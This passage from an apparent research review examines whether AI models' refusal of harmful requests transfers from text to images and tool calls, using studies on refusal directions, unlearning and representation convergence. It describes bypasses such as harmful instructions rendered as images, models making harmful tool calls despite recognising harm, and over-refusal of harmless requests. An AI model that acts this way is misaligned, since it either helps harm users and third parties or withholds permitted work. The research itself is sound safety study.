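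3. The readout that turns this state into a refusal also works when the input is a picture or the output would be a tool call.
4. The model therefore refuses in these cases too, although it has had no examples of them.

A concept that text, pictures and actions share makes the second step true, but the first and third can still fail.

### What training ties refusal to

The state that produces refusals after training might represent the danger itself or only the way people phrase dangerous requests.

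*Before Retrieval Begins* splits harmful requests into a topic (such as a controlled substance), an operation (such as explaining how to produce it) and a demand for detail (such as "step by step"). It replaces the topic or the operation with something neutral, or drops the demand for detail, and measures how often seven models go on to fetch a web page that would help. On average, replacing the operation changed this rate by 19 percentage points, replacing the topic by 8 and dropping the demand for detail by 7. Whether the models fetched a page therefore depended more on what the user wanted to do than on the mention of a dangerous substance, as developers would hope.

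The same result is less encouraging for pictures. A photograph can show a drug laboratory, but the requested operation usually comes from the typed question, and "what are the steps here?" sounds harmless. If refusal depends mainly on the operation, the photograph may do little to trigger it.

In *One Modality to Forget Them All*, Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026) studied unlearning, which is training meant to remove harmful knowledge or behavior. Their version lowers the probability of harmful answers, raises the probability of a fixed refusal, and keeps ordinary answers close to what they were. After unlearning on text alone, the adapted model LLaVA-1.5 gave harmful answers to 0.4% of harmful pictures. Unlearning on pictures alone carried over less well, and the model still gave harmful answers to 13.9% of harmful typed requests.

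However, the text training was easy to get around. Presenting harmful instructions as images of written words recovered as much as 58 to 69% of the behavior that training had suppressed. An image of a written instruction means the same as the typed one, so the training should have carried over easily. The failure suggests that training had changed how the models responded to certain forms of input more than how they responded to the harm.

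### Recognizing harm without refusing

Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, tested the second and third steps together. They gave eight models the same harmful requests in ordinary chat and with tools, and derived a direction for harm in each setting. They then used the direction from chat to score pairs of requests made with tools available, one harmful and one harmless. The harmful request scored higher in 76 to 91% of pairs, depending on the model. So most of what the models represented about harm in chat remained when they had tools.

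The readout had changed much more. In chat, the models refused even requests with fairly low harm scores, but with tools they refused only when the score was much higher. Among the lowest-scoring third of requests, the refusal rate was 43 to 98 percentage points lower with tools than in chat. Part of the difference may come from how the researchers counted refusals, since a second model judged the chat answers while a program checked for tool calls. But the gap is large, and some of it appeared as soon as the tools were visible, even when the models were told to reply in prose.

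A shared concept is therefore not enough. *Before Retrieval Begins* found that its models wrote refusals alongside 33.6% of the harmful tool calls they made. *Behavior Beyond Text* found that in four of five models, restoring a weakened refusal signal reversed only a minority of unsafe calls. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) lists other cases in which researchers could read something from a model's activations, but changing it had no effect on behavior.

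Developers can also teach a model a value without a shared concept, by training it separately in each modality. For example, they could train a model to refuse harmful typed requests and then use separate examples to train it to refuse harmful pictures. The model might then have two unconnected internal states that each lead to refusal. It would behave well in both modalities, but developers would have to repeat the work for every value and every modality. If they later used text examples to relax a rule about drug doses, the model might still refuse photographs of prescriptions.

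Extra training does not always have this result. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes training models to refuse harmful requests to locate things in an image. In one model, training raised the score for these requests from 0.08 to 0.49 on a scale running from a harmless reference toward a harmful one associated with refusal. The score for harmless requests rose from 0.04 to 0.11. The new examples seem to have connected the harmful requests to a state that already led to refusal, which is easier than building another one and more likely to keep the two modalities consistent.

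### A toy model

Suppose a model refuses whenever an input's score along the text direction for harm is above 0.5. The score is

$$s = b + g\cos\theta \cdot h$$

where $h$ is 1 for a harmful input and 0 for a harmless one. The strength of the harm signal is $g$, and $\theta$ is the angle between the direction along which harm varies in this modality and the direction along which it varies in text. The offset $b$ is whatever the modality adds to every input regardless of content. For text there is no offset, the strength is 1 and the angle is zero, so harmful requests score 1, harmless ones score 0, and the model gets everything right. Pictures can differ in four ways:

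| Difference in pictures | Harmful picture | Harmless picture | What the model does | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offset of +0.8 | 1.8 | 0.8 | Refuses both | Subtract 0.8 |
| Offset of −0.8 | 0.2 | −0.8 | Answers both | Add 0.8 |
| Signal weakened to 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | Answers both | Strengthen the signal |
| Direction rotated to a cosine of 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | Answers both | Train a readout on pictures, or rotate the direction back |

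With either offset, harmful and harmless pictures are still a full point apart, so the concept is intact and only its zero point has moved. Developers can measure the offset without collecting any harmful pictures. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, found that activations for both safe and unsafe images were shifted toward refusal, and corrected for this by subtracting the average activation for randomly colored images. A positive offset is easy to mistake for good values because the model refuses every harmful picture, and the problem shows up only on harmless ones.

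Refusal rates on harmful and harmless requests can separate an offset from a loss of signal. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, attached a plain white image to typed requests and calculated

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big(z(H) + z(F)\big)$$

where $H$ is the share of harmful requests the model refuses, $F$ is the share of harmless ones it refuses, and $z$ converts a share into a position on a bell curve. The separation $d'$ measures how well refusals distinguish harmful from harmless requests, and $c$ is the threshold for refusing. With the white image, one version of LLaVA-1.5 went from refusing 61.8% of harmful requests to 29.3%, and from 20.9% of harmless ones to 4.8%. Its separation stayed at about 1.1 while its threshold rose by 0.85, which is almost purely an offset. Another model, Pixtral-12B,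 refused 48.2% of harmful requests without the image and 23.8% with it, but its refusals of harmless ones barely changed. Its separation fell from about 1.75 to 1.0, so it had lost some of its ability to tell the two apart as well.

Weakening and rotation are harder to distinguish. In the toy model, both make the model answer harmful and harmless pictures alike, and counting refusals cannot distinguish them because the score depends only on the product of $g$ and $\cos\theta$. A signal of strength 0.2 in the original direction gives exactly the same scores as a full-strength signal with a cosine of 0.2.

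Researchers can tell rotation from weakening by training a new readout on pictures without changing the model's activations. After rotation, the new readout can use the direction along which harmful and harmless pictures differ, which recovers the full separation of 1. After weakening, it recovers at most 0.3, because the activations for harmful and harmless pictures are only that far apart.

Lowering the threshold to 0.1 would repair either fault if the scores were exact, but real scores vary from one input to the next. Suppose they typically vary by 0.2 in every direction, and developers always put the threshold halfway between the harmful and harmless averages. With the old text direction, the model would then get about 31% of rotated cases and 23% of weakened ones wrong. A readout trained on pictures would cut the errors to under 1% after rotation but leave them at 23% after weakening.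 Retraining the readout therefore does almost nothing when the signal is weak, and developers would do better to improve the image encoder or the projector.

Real models can tolerate more rotation than the toy model can. In Llama-3.1-8B, Rodríguez and colleagues found a cosine of only 0.22 between the harm direction in chat and the one in tool use. The chat direction still ranked 81% of tool-use pairs correctly, compared with 89% for the direction derived from tool use. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so a small separation can be enough if it lies in a direction where they otherwise vary little. A low cosine is therefore a reason to check for rotation, but it does not prove that the text direction has stopped working.

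### Where the comparison with patients breaks down

A model that has learned to refuse only text requests faces a problem with pictures like that of Molyneux's man, who was born blind, gains his sight, and must recognize by sight the shapes he knew by touch. Unlike him, the model has usually had a lot of practice connecting the two, in its case text and pictures.

*Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (Yang, Stice and colleagues, 2025) explains how this happens in adapted models. Developers show the model many captioned pictures and adjust the projector until the language model assigns a high probability to the right caption. This in effect teaches the model which pictures go with the word "cube", so it cannot be used to test Molyneux's question about cubes, or about knives and pipes.

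Captions may still leave out what matters for a model's values, because they describe what is in a picture and seldom mention whether anyone should help with it. For a picture of a man assembling a bomb, "a man working at a bench" might be an acceptable caption, and training a projector to help produce that caption would not teach it to pass on the danger. If every example of refusal was text, the model has never learned to recognize a picture it should refuse.

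Held's patients also improved within days because they went on using their eyes and hands, whereas a model's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it. It can therefore fail on the thousandth harmful picture just as it failed on the first. But a model's results are easier to interpret, because years of blindness can't have damaged it and researchers can repeat the same test without giving it practice.

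Molyneux asked only about recognition, and he could assume that a man who recognized the cube would say so. A model may recognize that a picture is harmful and answer anyway, and the patients' test has no equivalent of this failure. The comparison is weakest for tool calls, because the new modality is an output. A closer parallel would be someone who has only described cubes and then has to carve one.

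### What Locke and Leibniz would predict

On a Lockean view, a model's idea of harm in text and its idea of harm in pictures are separate until experience connects them. Training on text should then have no effect on how the model responds to pictures of a harm it has never seen paired with words. Teaching it the connection should help, perhaps quickly, but mainly for the kinds of harm in the training examples.

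On a Leibnizian view, both modalities give access to the same structure, and the model can work out the connection. Refusal should then extend to harms with no such pairing. Leibniz's two conditions also apply, so the model should do better if it knows that the picture may show something it has learned to refuse, and if it has time to reason. For example, it might succeed only when it can describe what it sees before answering.

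Ordinary tests can't decide between these views, because captioned training images supply the experience that Locke thought necessary. If a model refuses to help with a photographed pipe bomb, Locke could say that it learned the connection from captioned pictures of pipes. In a better test, developers would keep a dangerous device out of every training picture, describe it in text, train the model in text to refuse help with it, and then show the model a photograph of it. On the Lockean view the model should comply, and on the Leibnizian view it should refuse, at least if it knows what to look for.

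Barbano, Molinaro and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Transfer Across Modalities with Natural Language Supervision*, came close to this with harmless objects when they asked a slightly revised version of Molyneux's question, about models that already have some vision. A version of CLIP, which matches pictures to text, recognized none of their ten photographs of moon gates, which are circular openings in garden walls. After training based only on a written description, it recognized six, while its accuracy on a general test fell from 58.1% to 56.4%. But the method generated artificial pictures from the description and trained the image encoder on them, so the model was more like a blind man who practices picturing a cube before his operation than one who recognizes it at first sight.

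Some repairs work without any harmful pictures, which counts against the more extreme Lockean position that developers must teach values separately for each modality. One repair subtracts the average for colored images. Another, from Yang and colleagues, changes caption training to bring the representations of pictures closer to those of words. This reduced unsafe answers by up to 16.3% on various tests, with no extra safety examples. In both cases, the model had apparently learned to refuse from text, but pictures were not triggering that refusal properly. Neither result shows whether the connection came from captions or from a structure that the two modalities share.

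### Natural abstractions

The second step of the argument would be more secure if learners tended to arrive at the same concepts whatever they learned from. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth has defended a claim like this, called the natural abstraction hypothesis. *Natural Abstractions* (2023) summarized the reasoning. A mouse running from a cat needs to know where the cat is and which way it is moving. It doesn't need to know how each hair moves, because the effects of a single hair are lost in noise before they reach the mouse. Anything else that has to predict the cat should keep and discard much the same information. Useful information also tends to be available from many places. For example, you can work out the speed of a turning gear from any small patch of it.

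Text and pictures both record events indirectly. If the hypothesis is true, a model that learns from both should form similar concepts from each, and harm could be one of them. A shared concept seems more likely for injuries, which leave traces in photographs, medical records and diaries, than for deception, which may leave no visible trace.

The main objection is that the theorems behind the hypothesis concern what information a system has, not how the system encodes it. Erik and colleagues give the example of a function that scrambles a message and is practically impossible to reverse. The scrambled version contains all the information in the original, but nobody can use it. Likewise, a model could get everything it needs to identify harm from pictures but encode it in a form that the text readout can't use. The rotated case in the toy model is a mild example. No one had proved that different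 learners must converge on the same concepts, and the experimental evidence was mixed. In some experiments, networks with the same design and training data learned different representations.

Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* (2020) applies the idea to values. It gives a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained to predict the world will end up with a simple internal representation of human values. If they do, it gives only a 10 to 20% chance that later training will make a system act on that representation. Human feedback is an imperfect stand-in for what people value, and a system might score better by learning what the people giving it tend to approve.

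These are one person's guesses, and they predate the current models. The difference between them is still useful because it shows that most of the doubt is about the first step of the argument. It is unclear how learning what people approve of in typed answers would help a model judge a wire transfer.

### Mismatched generalization

A more pessimistic idea is that a model's capabilities usually generalize further than its safety training. Researchers call this mismatched generalization, and Balaji and colleagues mention new input modalities as one place it occurs. For example, a model may be able to read a handwritten recipe for explosives in a photograph even though none of the refusals it was trained on involved handwriting.

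One explanation is that almost all training gives a model feedback on its capabilities. A model that misreads a picture makes mistakes in captioning, answering questions and nearly any other task that uses pictures, so most training on pictures corrects the misreading. But failing to refuse counts as a mistake only in examples designed to teach refusal.

The main objection to this idea is that it doesn't predict when a gap will appear. If the same layers process text and pictures, refusals could transfer between them the way skills do, as they largely did when LLaVA-1.5 unlearned harmful answers in text. The idea also implies that models will refuse too little in unfamiliar settings, which is not always true. Zhang and colleagues tested 22 combinations of model and reasoning mode, and the white image made 7 of them more willing to answer but 10 more likely to refuse. A defender of the idea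 could reply that safety training fails in both directions in unfamiliar settings, but then the idea no longer predicts whether a given model will refuse too much or too little.

Value training can have less effect on inputs unlike the training examples, even when the modality stays the same. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training a model further on documents meant to encourage good conduct. The effect was clear on tests that resembled the documents and faded as the tests became less similar. On more realistic tests of chat and agent tasks, training on good examples and training on bad ones gave similar results. A model that refuses harmful typed requests but complies with a harmful picture may therefore have failed because the picture was unfamiliar, rather than because it was a picture. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare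 harmful pictures with typed requests that are equally unlike the training examples.

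## Comparing text and image representations

The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts that different learners tend to arrive at the same concepts. If so, a model that has only read text and a model that has only seen pictures should organize the world in similar ways. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is increasingly true, and proposes that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever kind of data they learn from. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners know real objects only by their shadows on a wall. Pictures and text would be two sets of shadows of the same objects. Phillip Isola, who co-wrote the paper, told Quanta Magazine that half the community thinks the hypothesis is obvious and the other half thinks it is obviously wrong.

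Huh and colleagues expect convergence because few representations are good for many tasks at once, and because larger models are more likely to find the best of them. They also give a proof for an idealized world. Suppose a model learns how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance:

$$K(a,b) = \log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

If rain and umbrellas each appear in 10% of scenes, and both appear in 5%, they occur together five times as often as chance predicts. A model trained on photographs and one trained on captions would both learn the log of this ratio, log 5, and so would place rain and umbrellas equally close together. Huh and colleagues found something similar for real colors, which fall into roughly the same arrangement whether a model learns which ones occur together from pictures or from text.

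The proof requires each scene to have exactly one picture and one caption, with neither leaving anything out. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic, since no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". When pictures and text carry different information, they expect the representations to agree only on the information they share. This could seriously limit agreement on deception, which a picture alone cannot show. They also apply the hypothesis to Molyneux's question and conclude that the man would fail at first but succeed after some experience of seeing.

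### Counting shared neighbors

An image model and a language model usually produce lists of different lengths, and the tenth number in one has nothing to do with the tenth in the other. Researchers therefore compare which items each model places close together. They take a set of pictures with captions. For each item $i$, they find the $k$ pictures nearest to its picture in the image model and the $k$ captions nearest to its caption in the language model. The mutual nearest-neighbor score is the share of neighbors that appear in both sets:

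$$m(i) = \frac{1}{k}\,\big|\,S_{\text{image}}(i) \cap S_{\text{text}}(i)\,\big|$$

The overall score is the average over all items. Here is a made-up example with five items and $k = 2$, in which the image model groups blades together and the language model associates knives with kitchens:

| Item | Nearest two pictures | Nearest two captions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knife | scalpel, hammer | loaf, hammer | 0.5 |
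| Scalpel | knife, hammer | hammer, knife | 1 |
| Hammer | scalpel, knife | scalpel, knife | 1 |
| Loaf | apple, hammer | knife, apple | 0.5 |
| Apple | loaf, hammer | loaf, knife | 0.5 |

The average is 0.7, only 0.2 above what two unrelated models would average. That baseline is $k/(n-1)$, where $n$ is the number of items, which is 0.5 here. With $k = 4$, the score would be 1 whatever the models had learned, because every other item would count as a neighbor.

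Huh and colleagues used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions and set $k$ to 10, so unrelated models would score about 0.01. Language models that were better at predicting text scored higher when compared with image models, but the highest score was only 0.16. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap reflected noise or major differences.

### What happens in larger collections

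In a small collection, an item's nearest neighbor may not be very similar to it. If a set of 1,024 pictures contains only two cars, both models will probably pair them. In a set of a million, the image model may pick another car photographed from the same angle while the language model picks a caption about the same type of car, so their choices no longer match even though both are reasonable.

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) tested this by searching for neighbors of the same 1,024 items in larger and larger collections. They compared DINOv2, an image model trained without captions, with the language model OpenLLaMA. With $k = 10$, the score fell from 0.135 in the original collection to 0.008 among 15 million items. With $k = 1$, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. Pairs of image models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger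 collections, so a bigger collection doesn't by itself bring the score close to zero.

A score of 0.008 is still thousands of times higher than chance among 15 million items. But when Koepke and colleagues looked at examples of matching nearest neighbors in the larger collections, most were near-duplicates they had failed to remove, such as the same picture cropped slightly differently.

When they let $k$ grow with the collection, so that it always covered the nearest 1%, the score stayed stable. The nearest 1% is about 10 items out of 1,024, but 150,000 out of 15 million. The two models therefore place a picture in the same large group but give it different closest neighbors within that group. The original test, with 10 neighbors out of 1,024, measured only whether the large groups matched. Koepke and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared text with video and with audio, in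 collections of up to 100,000 items.

They also checked whether stronger language models still agree more with image models. They repeated the original test with 55 language models, including recent ones, and measured the models' ability with tests of science, general knowledge, logic and arithmetic. The recent models agreed with the image model DINOv2 less than the trend among older models had suggested, and agreement seemed to have leveled off. The trend partly continued when they measured ability by how well the models predict text or complete everyday scenarios. They used the same image models throughout, so a better image model might raise the limit on agreement.

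One objection is that ordinary captions leave out most of what is in a picture, so a language model cannot match its finer details. Koepke and colleagues therefore had another model write descriptions of up to 500 words for pictures from ImageNet, a large collection sorted into categories. Longer descriptions increased the agreement between text and image models, but only up to somewhere between 100 and 250 words. This agreement reached 83 to 92% of that between two image models on a measure that mostly reflects broad differences, but only 51 to 58% on a stricter measure that ranks every pair of items by distance and compares the rankings.

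Koepke and colleagues conclude that text and image models share coarse categories but arrange the details differently. However, when they ranked only pairs of pictures from the same category, agreement between text and image models rose to 77–85% of the level between image models, which fits that conclusion less well. Text and image models may therefore represent the differences among dogs, for example, fairly similarly, but differ more in how they represent dogs relative to everything else.

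### Corrections and replies

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found two reasons larger models can look more alike than they are. Some similarity measures rise with the length of the lists of numbers a model produces, even if the numbers are random. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper models more chances of a high score by luck.

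To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so they no longer matched the pictures, recalculated the best match many times, and counted only similarity above what the shuffled data produced. One widely used measure compares all the similarities between items at once. Its correlation with the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction, while the correlation for the nearest-neighbor score stayed at about 0.85. As ability increased, the models' representations became more alike in which items were neighbors, but not in how far apart the items were.

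Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which models converge on which items are near each other. Koepke and colleagues reply that this test also used 10 neighbors out of 1,024, so the agreement that remained is the same coarse agreement they found. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) adds that one kind of measure compares which items are neighbors and the other compares how similar items are, so the two differ in more than whether they capture local or global structure.

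Koepke and colleagues thank Isola for discussing their disagreements openly, but their paper doesn't record his side of the argument. Two other groups have since defended parts of the hypothesis.

Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean*, argue that poor captions hide the trend for language models with more general knowledge to agree more with image models. Among 21 language models, the correlation between general knowledge and agreement with an image model was 0.46 with Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with careful human-written descriptions. It was still 0.59 when they cut those descriptions to a tenth of their length, so caption quality seems to matter more than length. With better captions, the best text and image pairs scored above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same modality. This is good evidence that the trend hasn't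 stopped, but Herbst and colleagues also used 10 neighbors out of 1,024, so it doesn't show that models now agree about finer details.

Balestriero and LeCun (2026) argue in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* that what a model learns to treat as alike matters more than its size. Suppose one model learns to represent two photographs of the same scene similarly, and another does the same with two descriptions of the scene. Balestriero and LeCun prove that, under idealized conditions, the two models will learn the same representation except for a rotation. A model that instead learns from two pieces of one photograph or document may also keep details that the other modality cannot match, such as camera angle or word choice. They argue that ordinary language models learn this way.

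The paper's own text model, with 109 million parameters, scored 0.184 for agreement with the image model DINOv2, while a language model with 72 billion parameters scored 0.154. This was the same benchmark of 1,024 Wikipedia pictures, so the improvement may be only in coarse agreement. The proof also assumes that every description is enough to identify the scene, but few captions are that detailed.

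Even if two models met the conditions of the proof, developers would have to find and reverse the rotation before a readout trained on one could work on the other. Balestriero and LeCun show that finding the rotation takes only as many matched examples as the representation has dimensions, provided the examples are varied enough. Under these ideal conditions, the examples could all be harmless, since the same rotation applies to every input.

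### Features that respond to several forms

The similarity scores average over everything a model represents. Some researchers have instead looked for single units or features that respond to one thing in several forms.

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes a neuron in the image encoder of an early version of CLIP that responded to the comic-book character Spider-Man, to a photograph of a spider and to a picture of the word "spider". It resembled neurons found in the human brain about fifteen years earlier, including one that responded to photographs and sketches of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name. Because CLIP's neuron received the word "spider" as an image, the finding shows that the image encoder had learned to recognize written words, but not that it shared a neuron with the text encoder.

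According to OpenAI's summary of the work, a neuron for finance responded both to piggy banks and to the characters "$$$", and adding those characters to a picture of a dog made CLIP classify it as a piggy bank. Another neuron linked the Middle East with terrorism. A feature that responds to several forms of a concept can therefore spread a mistake or a prejudice to all of them. The researchers also failed to find a neuron for San Francisco, although CLIP could often recognize photographs taken there. Searching neuron by neuron can miss a concept that a model spreads over many neurons.

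More recently, Tarng, Goel and Kauvar (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, a collection of preliminary results from Anthropic, studied Claude models' features for things that people can draw in text. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to split a model's activations into many features, few of them active at once. In Claude Haiku 3.5, one feature responded to descriptions of eyes in several languages, to the eyes of a face made of typed characters, and to the eyes of a face drawn in SVG, a code that describes pictures as shapes with coordinates. The researchers had removed every comment that might have revealed what the drawing showed.

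The eye feature depended on context. An "@" on its own did not activate it, but an "@" below the top of a typed head did. In the code, a circle activated it only if it came after a larger circle for the face. One would hope for this sensitivity to context in a concept of an eye, but the order of the code could also keep features from activating when they should. In a dog drawn by a person, features for noses stayed inactive until the researchers moved the nose after the eyes in the code, which presumably barely changed how the picture looked.

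Tarng and colleagues also tested whether such features affect what a model draws. Using ordinary sentences, they found a feature that made Claude Sonnet 4.5 more likely to write "smile", then steered against it while the model was drawing a face in SVG. The smile became a straight line and, with stronger steering, a frown, so the same feature affected both prose and drawing. Features that made the model produce a word were better for steering than features that only responded to the word in the input. If the same is true of harm, finding a feature that recognizes harm in several forms won't be enough to control what a model does about it.

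The model received all of these drawings as text, so the study doesn't show that the same features would respond to a photograph. Most of the features also stood for concrete things such as eyes, cats and wheels, and Tarng and colleagues leave open whether similar features exist for more abstract ideas.

### Recognizing what a model knows only from text

If concepts in text and images matched closely, a language model connected to an image encoder should recognize things that were missing from the captioned pictures used to connect them. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an experiment inspired by Molyneux's question. The image encoder had learned to classify photographs of things such as pizzas and umbrellas, and the language model had learned about the same things from text. The researchers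 then used captioned pictures to train the two to work together, leaving out every example that involved the concepts being tested.

The resulting model, a 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5, named the things missing from its captioned pictures in 21.5% of photographs, compared with 87.3% for a model whose captioned pictures included them. For a smaller captioning model, the figures were 1.2% and 84.0%.

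The score counted only answers that contained the right word. The larger model described a pizza as a large round pie with a crust, which captured much of what was in the picture and mainly lacked the name. But it wrongly described an umbrella as a colorful kite. The researchers also asked only what was in the picture and gave no hint of the kind Leibniz wanted, such as that one of the pictures showed a pizza.

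This is close to the test that would separate Locke's view from Leibniz's, but with harmless objects and no refusals. The result mostly favors Locke, because the model usually needed to see a thing paired with its name. But it did name some of the things missing from the captioned pictures, so some of what it had learned about other objects must have carried over. If a weapon were missing from those pictures, a similar model would probably describe its shape without connecting it to what it had read about the weapon.

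Written descriptions can fill some of these gaps. Barbano and colleagues used them to teach CLIP to recognize moon gates and tonometers (devices that measure pressure in the eye). After training, a larger version of CLIP recognized 79% of tonometer photographs, up from 32%, with almost no loss of accuracy on other pictures. With stronger training, the smaller version recognized every moon gate, but its accuracy on a general test fell by nearly 8 percentage points.

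The method failed to teach ViLT, a model that processes words and pictures in the same layers, to recognize moon gates. ViLT recognized none before or after training, at any setting the researchers tried. This may be because it was a weak model in general. Still, the failure is a reason not to assume that a model with shared layers can automatically use what it learns from text to interpret images.

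### Whether coarse agreement is enough

Similarity scores are correlational, so two models could represent exactly the same scenes as similar to a stabbing just because both respond to blood. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues more generally that methods that measure how representations vary together cannot settle what the representations are about.

A low score is also weaker evidence of failure than it seems. Herbst and colleagues found that CLIP's image and text encoders agreed less about which items are neighbors than some pairs of image and language models that had never been trained together, even though CLIP was trained specifically to match pictures with captions. Gideoni and colleagues, however, found that similarity predicts some failures. They built 37 versions of LLaVA with different image encoders, and the versions whose encoders agreed more with the language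 model did better on tests such as counting the legs of a three-legged chicken. But they did not change the similarity within a model to see whether its mistakes went away, so another difference between the encoders could explain the result.

Whether coarse agreement is enough depends on the value. If developers want a model to be careful with anything involving firearms, it may be enough for photographs of guns to fall in the same broad region as text about guns. Coarse agreement isn't enough for a rule about medicines, because photographs of a safe dose and a fatal dose may differ by a single digit on a label. It also isn't enough for a rule against violence if the model has to distinguish a surgeon from an attacker. In such cases the harmful and harmless pictures belong to the same coarse category, so agreement about the category doesn't help the model tell them apart.

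However, poor agreement about details does not show that a model will get these cases wrong. The nearest-neighbor score weights all details equally, and most of them, such as the angle of a car, have nothing to do with harm. Text and image models could disagree about thousands of these details and still distinguish surgeons from attackers in the same way. A more relevant test would use pictures that differ only in whether they show harm, with descriptions matched just as closely, and check whether each example's nearest neighbors in each model share its status as harmful or harmless.

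## Interventions on harm and refusal inside multimodal models

A model may represent a photograph and its description similarly without this affecting whether it refuses a request, so researchers also change the model's activations to see whether its answers change. Two studies from 2026 did this, and their findings seem to conflict. Li and colleagues found a small set of neurons that contribute to refusing harmful text, but no comparable set for harmful pictures. D'Incà and colleagues found that a refusal direction derived only from text also works for pictures.

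### Neurons that contribute to refusal

Li and colleagues studied ten vision-language models, six adapted and four natively multimodal. For the picture tests, they paired each of 2,417 harmful and 2,417 harmless pictures with the same neutral question, which asked for the steps of the activity shown. For the text tests, they used 900 harmful and 900 harmless typed requests.

The researchers then looked for neurons that contributed more to refusal than randomly chosen neurons did. For text, they found between 48 and 130 per model, at most about 0.01% of the total. For pictures, they found between 0 and 9, although they searched more parts of each model.

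Switching off the text neurons lowered refusals by 9 to 33 percentage points on typed requests like those used to find them, and by 2 to 21 points on requests from a different collection. Switching off the visual neurons lowered refusals by 3 to 40 points on pictures like those used to find them, but by no more than about 6 points on other pictures. More than four fifths of the harmful pictures came from one collection, so the visual neurons may have responded to something peculiar to that collection.

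Two models had no visual neurons, probably for different reasons. Gemma-4-31B refused over 90% of the harmful pictures, so it had a way of refusing them that didn't depend heavily on any one neuron. GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking refused fewer than 6%, so it showed little refusal behavior to explain.

Switching off the text neurons also lowered refusals when all the harm was in the picture, by about 20 points on average, from 65% to 46%. For openly harmful typed requests, the average fell by 43 points, from 92% to 49%. The text neurons therefore accounted for nearly half of the refusals of harmful text and about 30% of the refusals of harmful pictures. In Qwen3.5-9B, refusals fell more for pictures (33 points) than for text (8 points).

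So part of the pathway to refusal is shared, but that part may not be the concept of harm. Li and colleagues selected neurons for their effect on refusal. If a model had separate concepts of harm for text and pictures that both led to the same final step of refusing, this method could select neurons in that step. Some of the neurons may affect only the wording of refusals. When the researchers switched off the text neurons in Qwen3.5-9B, stock phrases such as "I cannot" became 30.5 points less common on one set of requests, but actual refusals fell by only 7.5 points.

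### Five directions or fifty

Li and colleagues also removed whole directions from the activations. They conclude that about five directions are enough to capture refusal of text, while capturing refusal of pictures takes at least 50. They could compare text and pictures in only four models, all from the Qwen family.

For one of these, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they also removed random directions. This table gives the fall in refusals, in percentage points:

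| Directions removed | Text | Text, random directions | Pictures | Pictures, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 30 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 33 | 11 |
| 50 | 6 | 3 | 53 | 25 |

After subtracting the effect of removing random directions, removing one direction lowered refusals of pictures by 25 points, removing five lowered them by 22, and removing fifty lowered them by 28, so nearly all of the specific effect came from a single direction. Without that subtraction, the effect on pictures seems to keep growing as more directions are removed, but the effect of removing random directions grows too. For text, the effect was never more than 5 points above random with up to 100 directions removed. The five text directions stopped mattering early, but they never accounted for much of the model's refusal.

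In the other three Qwen models, the effect on pictures grew by 9 to 35 points when the number of directions rose from five to fifty, but without the random comparison it is hard to know how much of that growth was specific to harm. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that pictures might need more directions than text, whether or not they show harm. The difference in the number of neurons is better evidence than the difference in the number of directions.

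### A harmless question beside a harmful picture

Li and colleagues conclude that refusal depends mainly on the text of a request. Part of their evidence is that nine of the ten models refused less than 26% of the time when a harmful picture came with an unrelated, harmless question.

It isn't clear that they should have refused more. A bread recipe hurts nobody, even if the person asking for it attaches a photograph of a fight. Li and colleagues count these refusals as errors. Some of the refusals may also have had nothing to do with harm, because models sometimes refused about as often when the photograph was harmless. Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 18.6% of harmless questions paired with a harmful picture and 18.4% of those paired with a harmless one.

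The neutral question is a fairer test, because listing the steps of a harmful activity could help someone carry it out. With that question, the models refused 10 to 93% of the time when the picture showed a harmful scene, and 62 to 100% when it contained a written harmful request. Every model refused the written version more often. This suggests that words trigger refusal more reliably than scenes do, although a written request also states exactly what the user wants, which a scene may not.

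Zhang and colleagues reject the conclusion that refusal depends mainly on text, because attaching a plain white image changed refusal rates by up to 34 points. An ordinary photograph had nearly the same effect in most cases. But an effect that is the same for any image doesn't show that models respond to harm in pictures. Models could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones mainly by their text, while the presence of an image makes them more or less likely to refuse both. Li and colleagues were also unlikely to see large changes, because they kept only harmful requests that at least eight of their ten models refused as plain text.

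### A refusal direction from text

D'Incà and colleagues derived their refusal direction from typed requests, by comparing harmful ones that the model refused with harmless ones that it answered. They then showed the model safe and unsafe pictures and measured how well this direction told them apart:

$$\mathrm{Sep} = \operatorname{mean}_{\text{unsafe}} \cos(h, \hat r) - \operatorname{mean}_{\text{safe}} \cos(h, \hat r)$$

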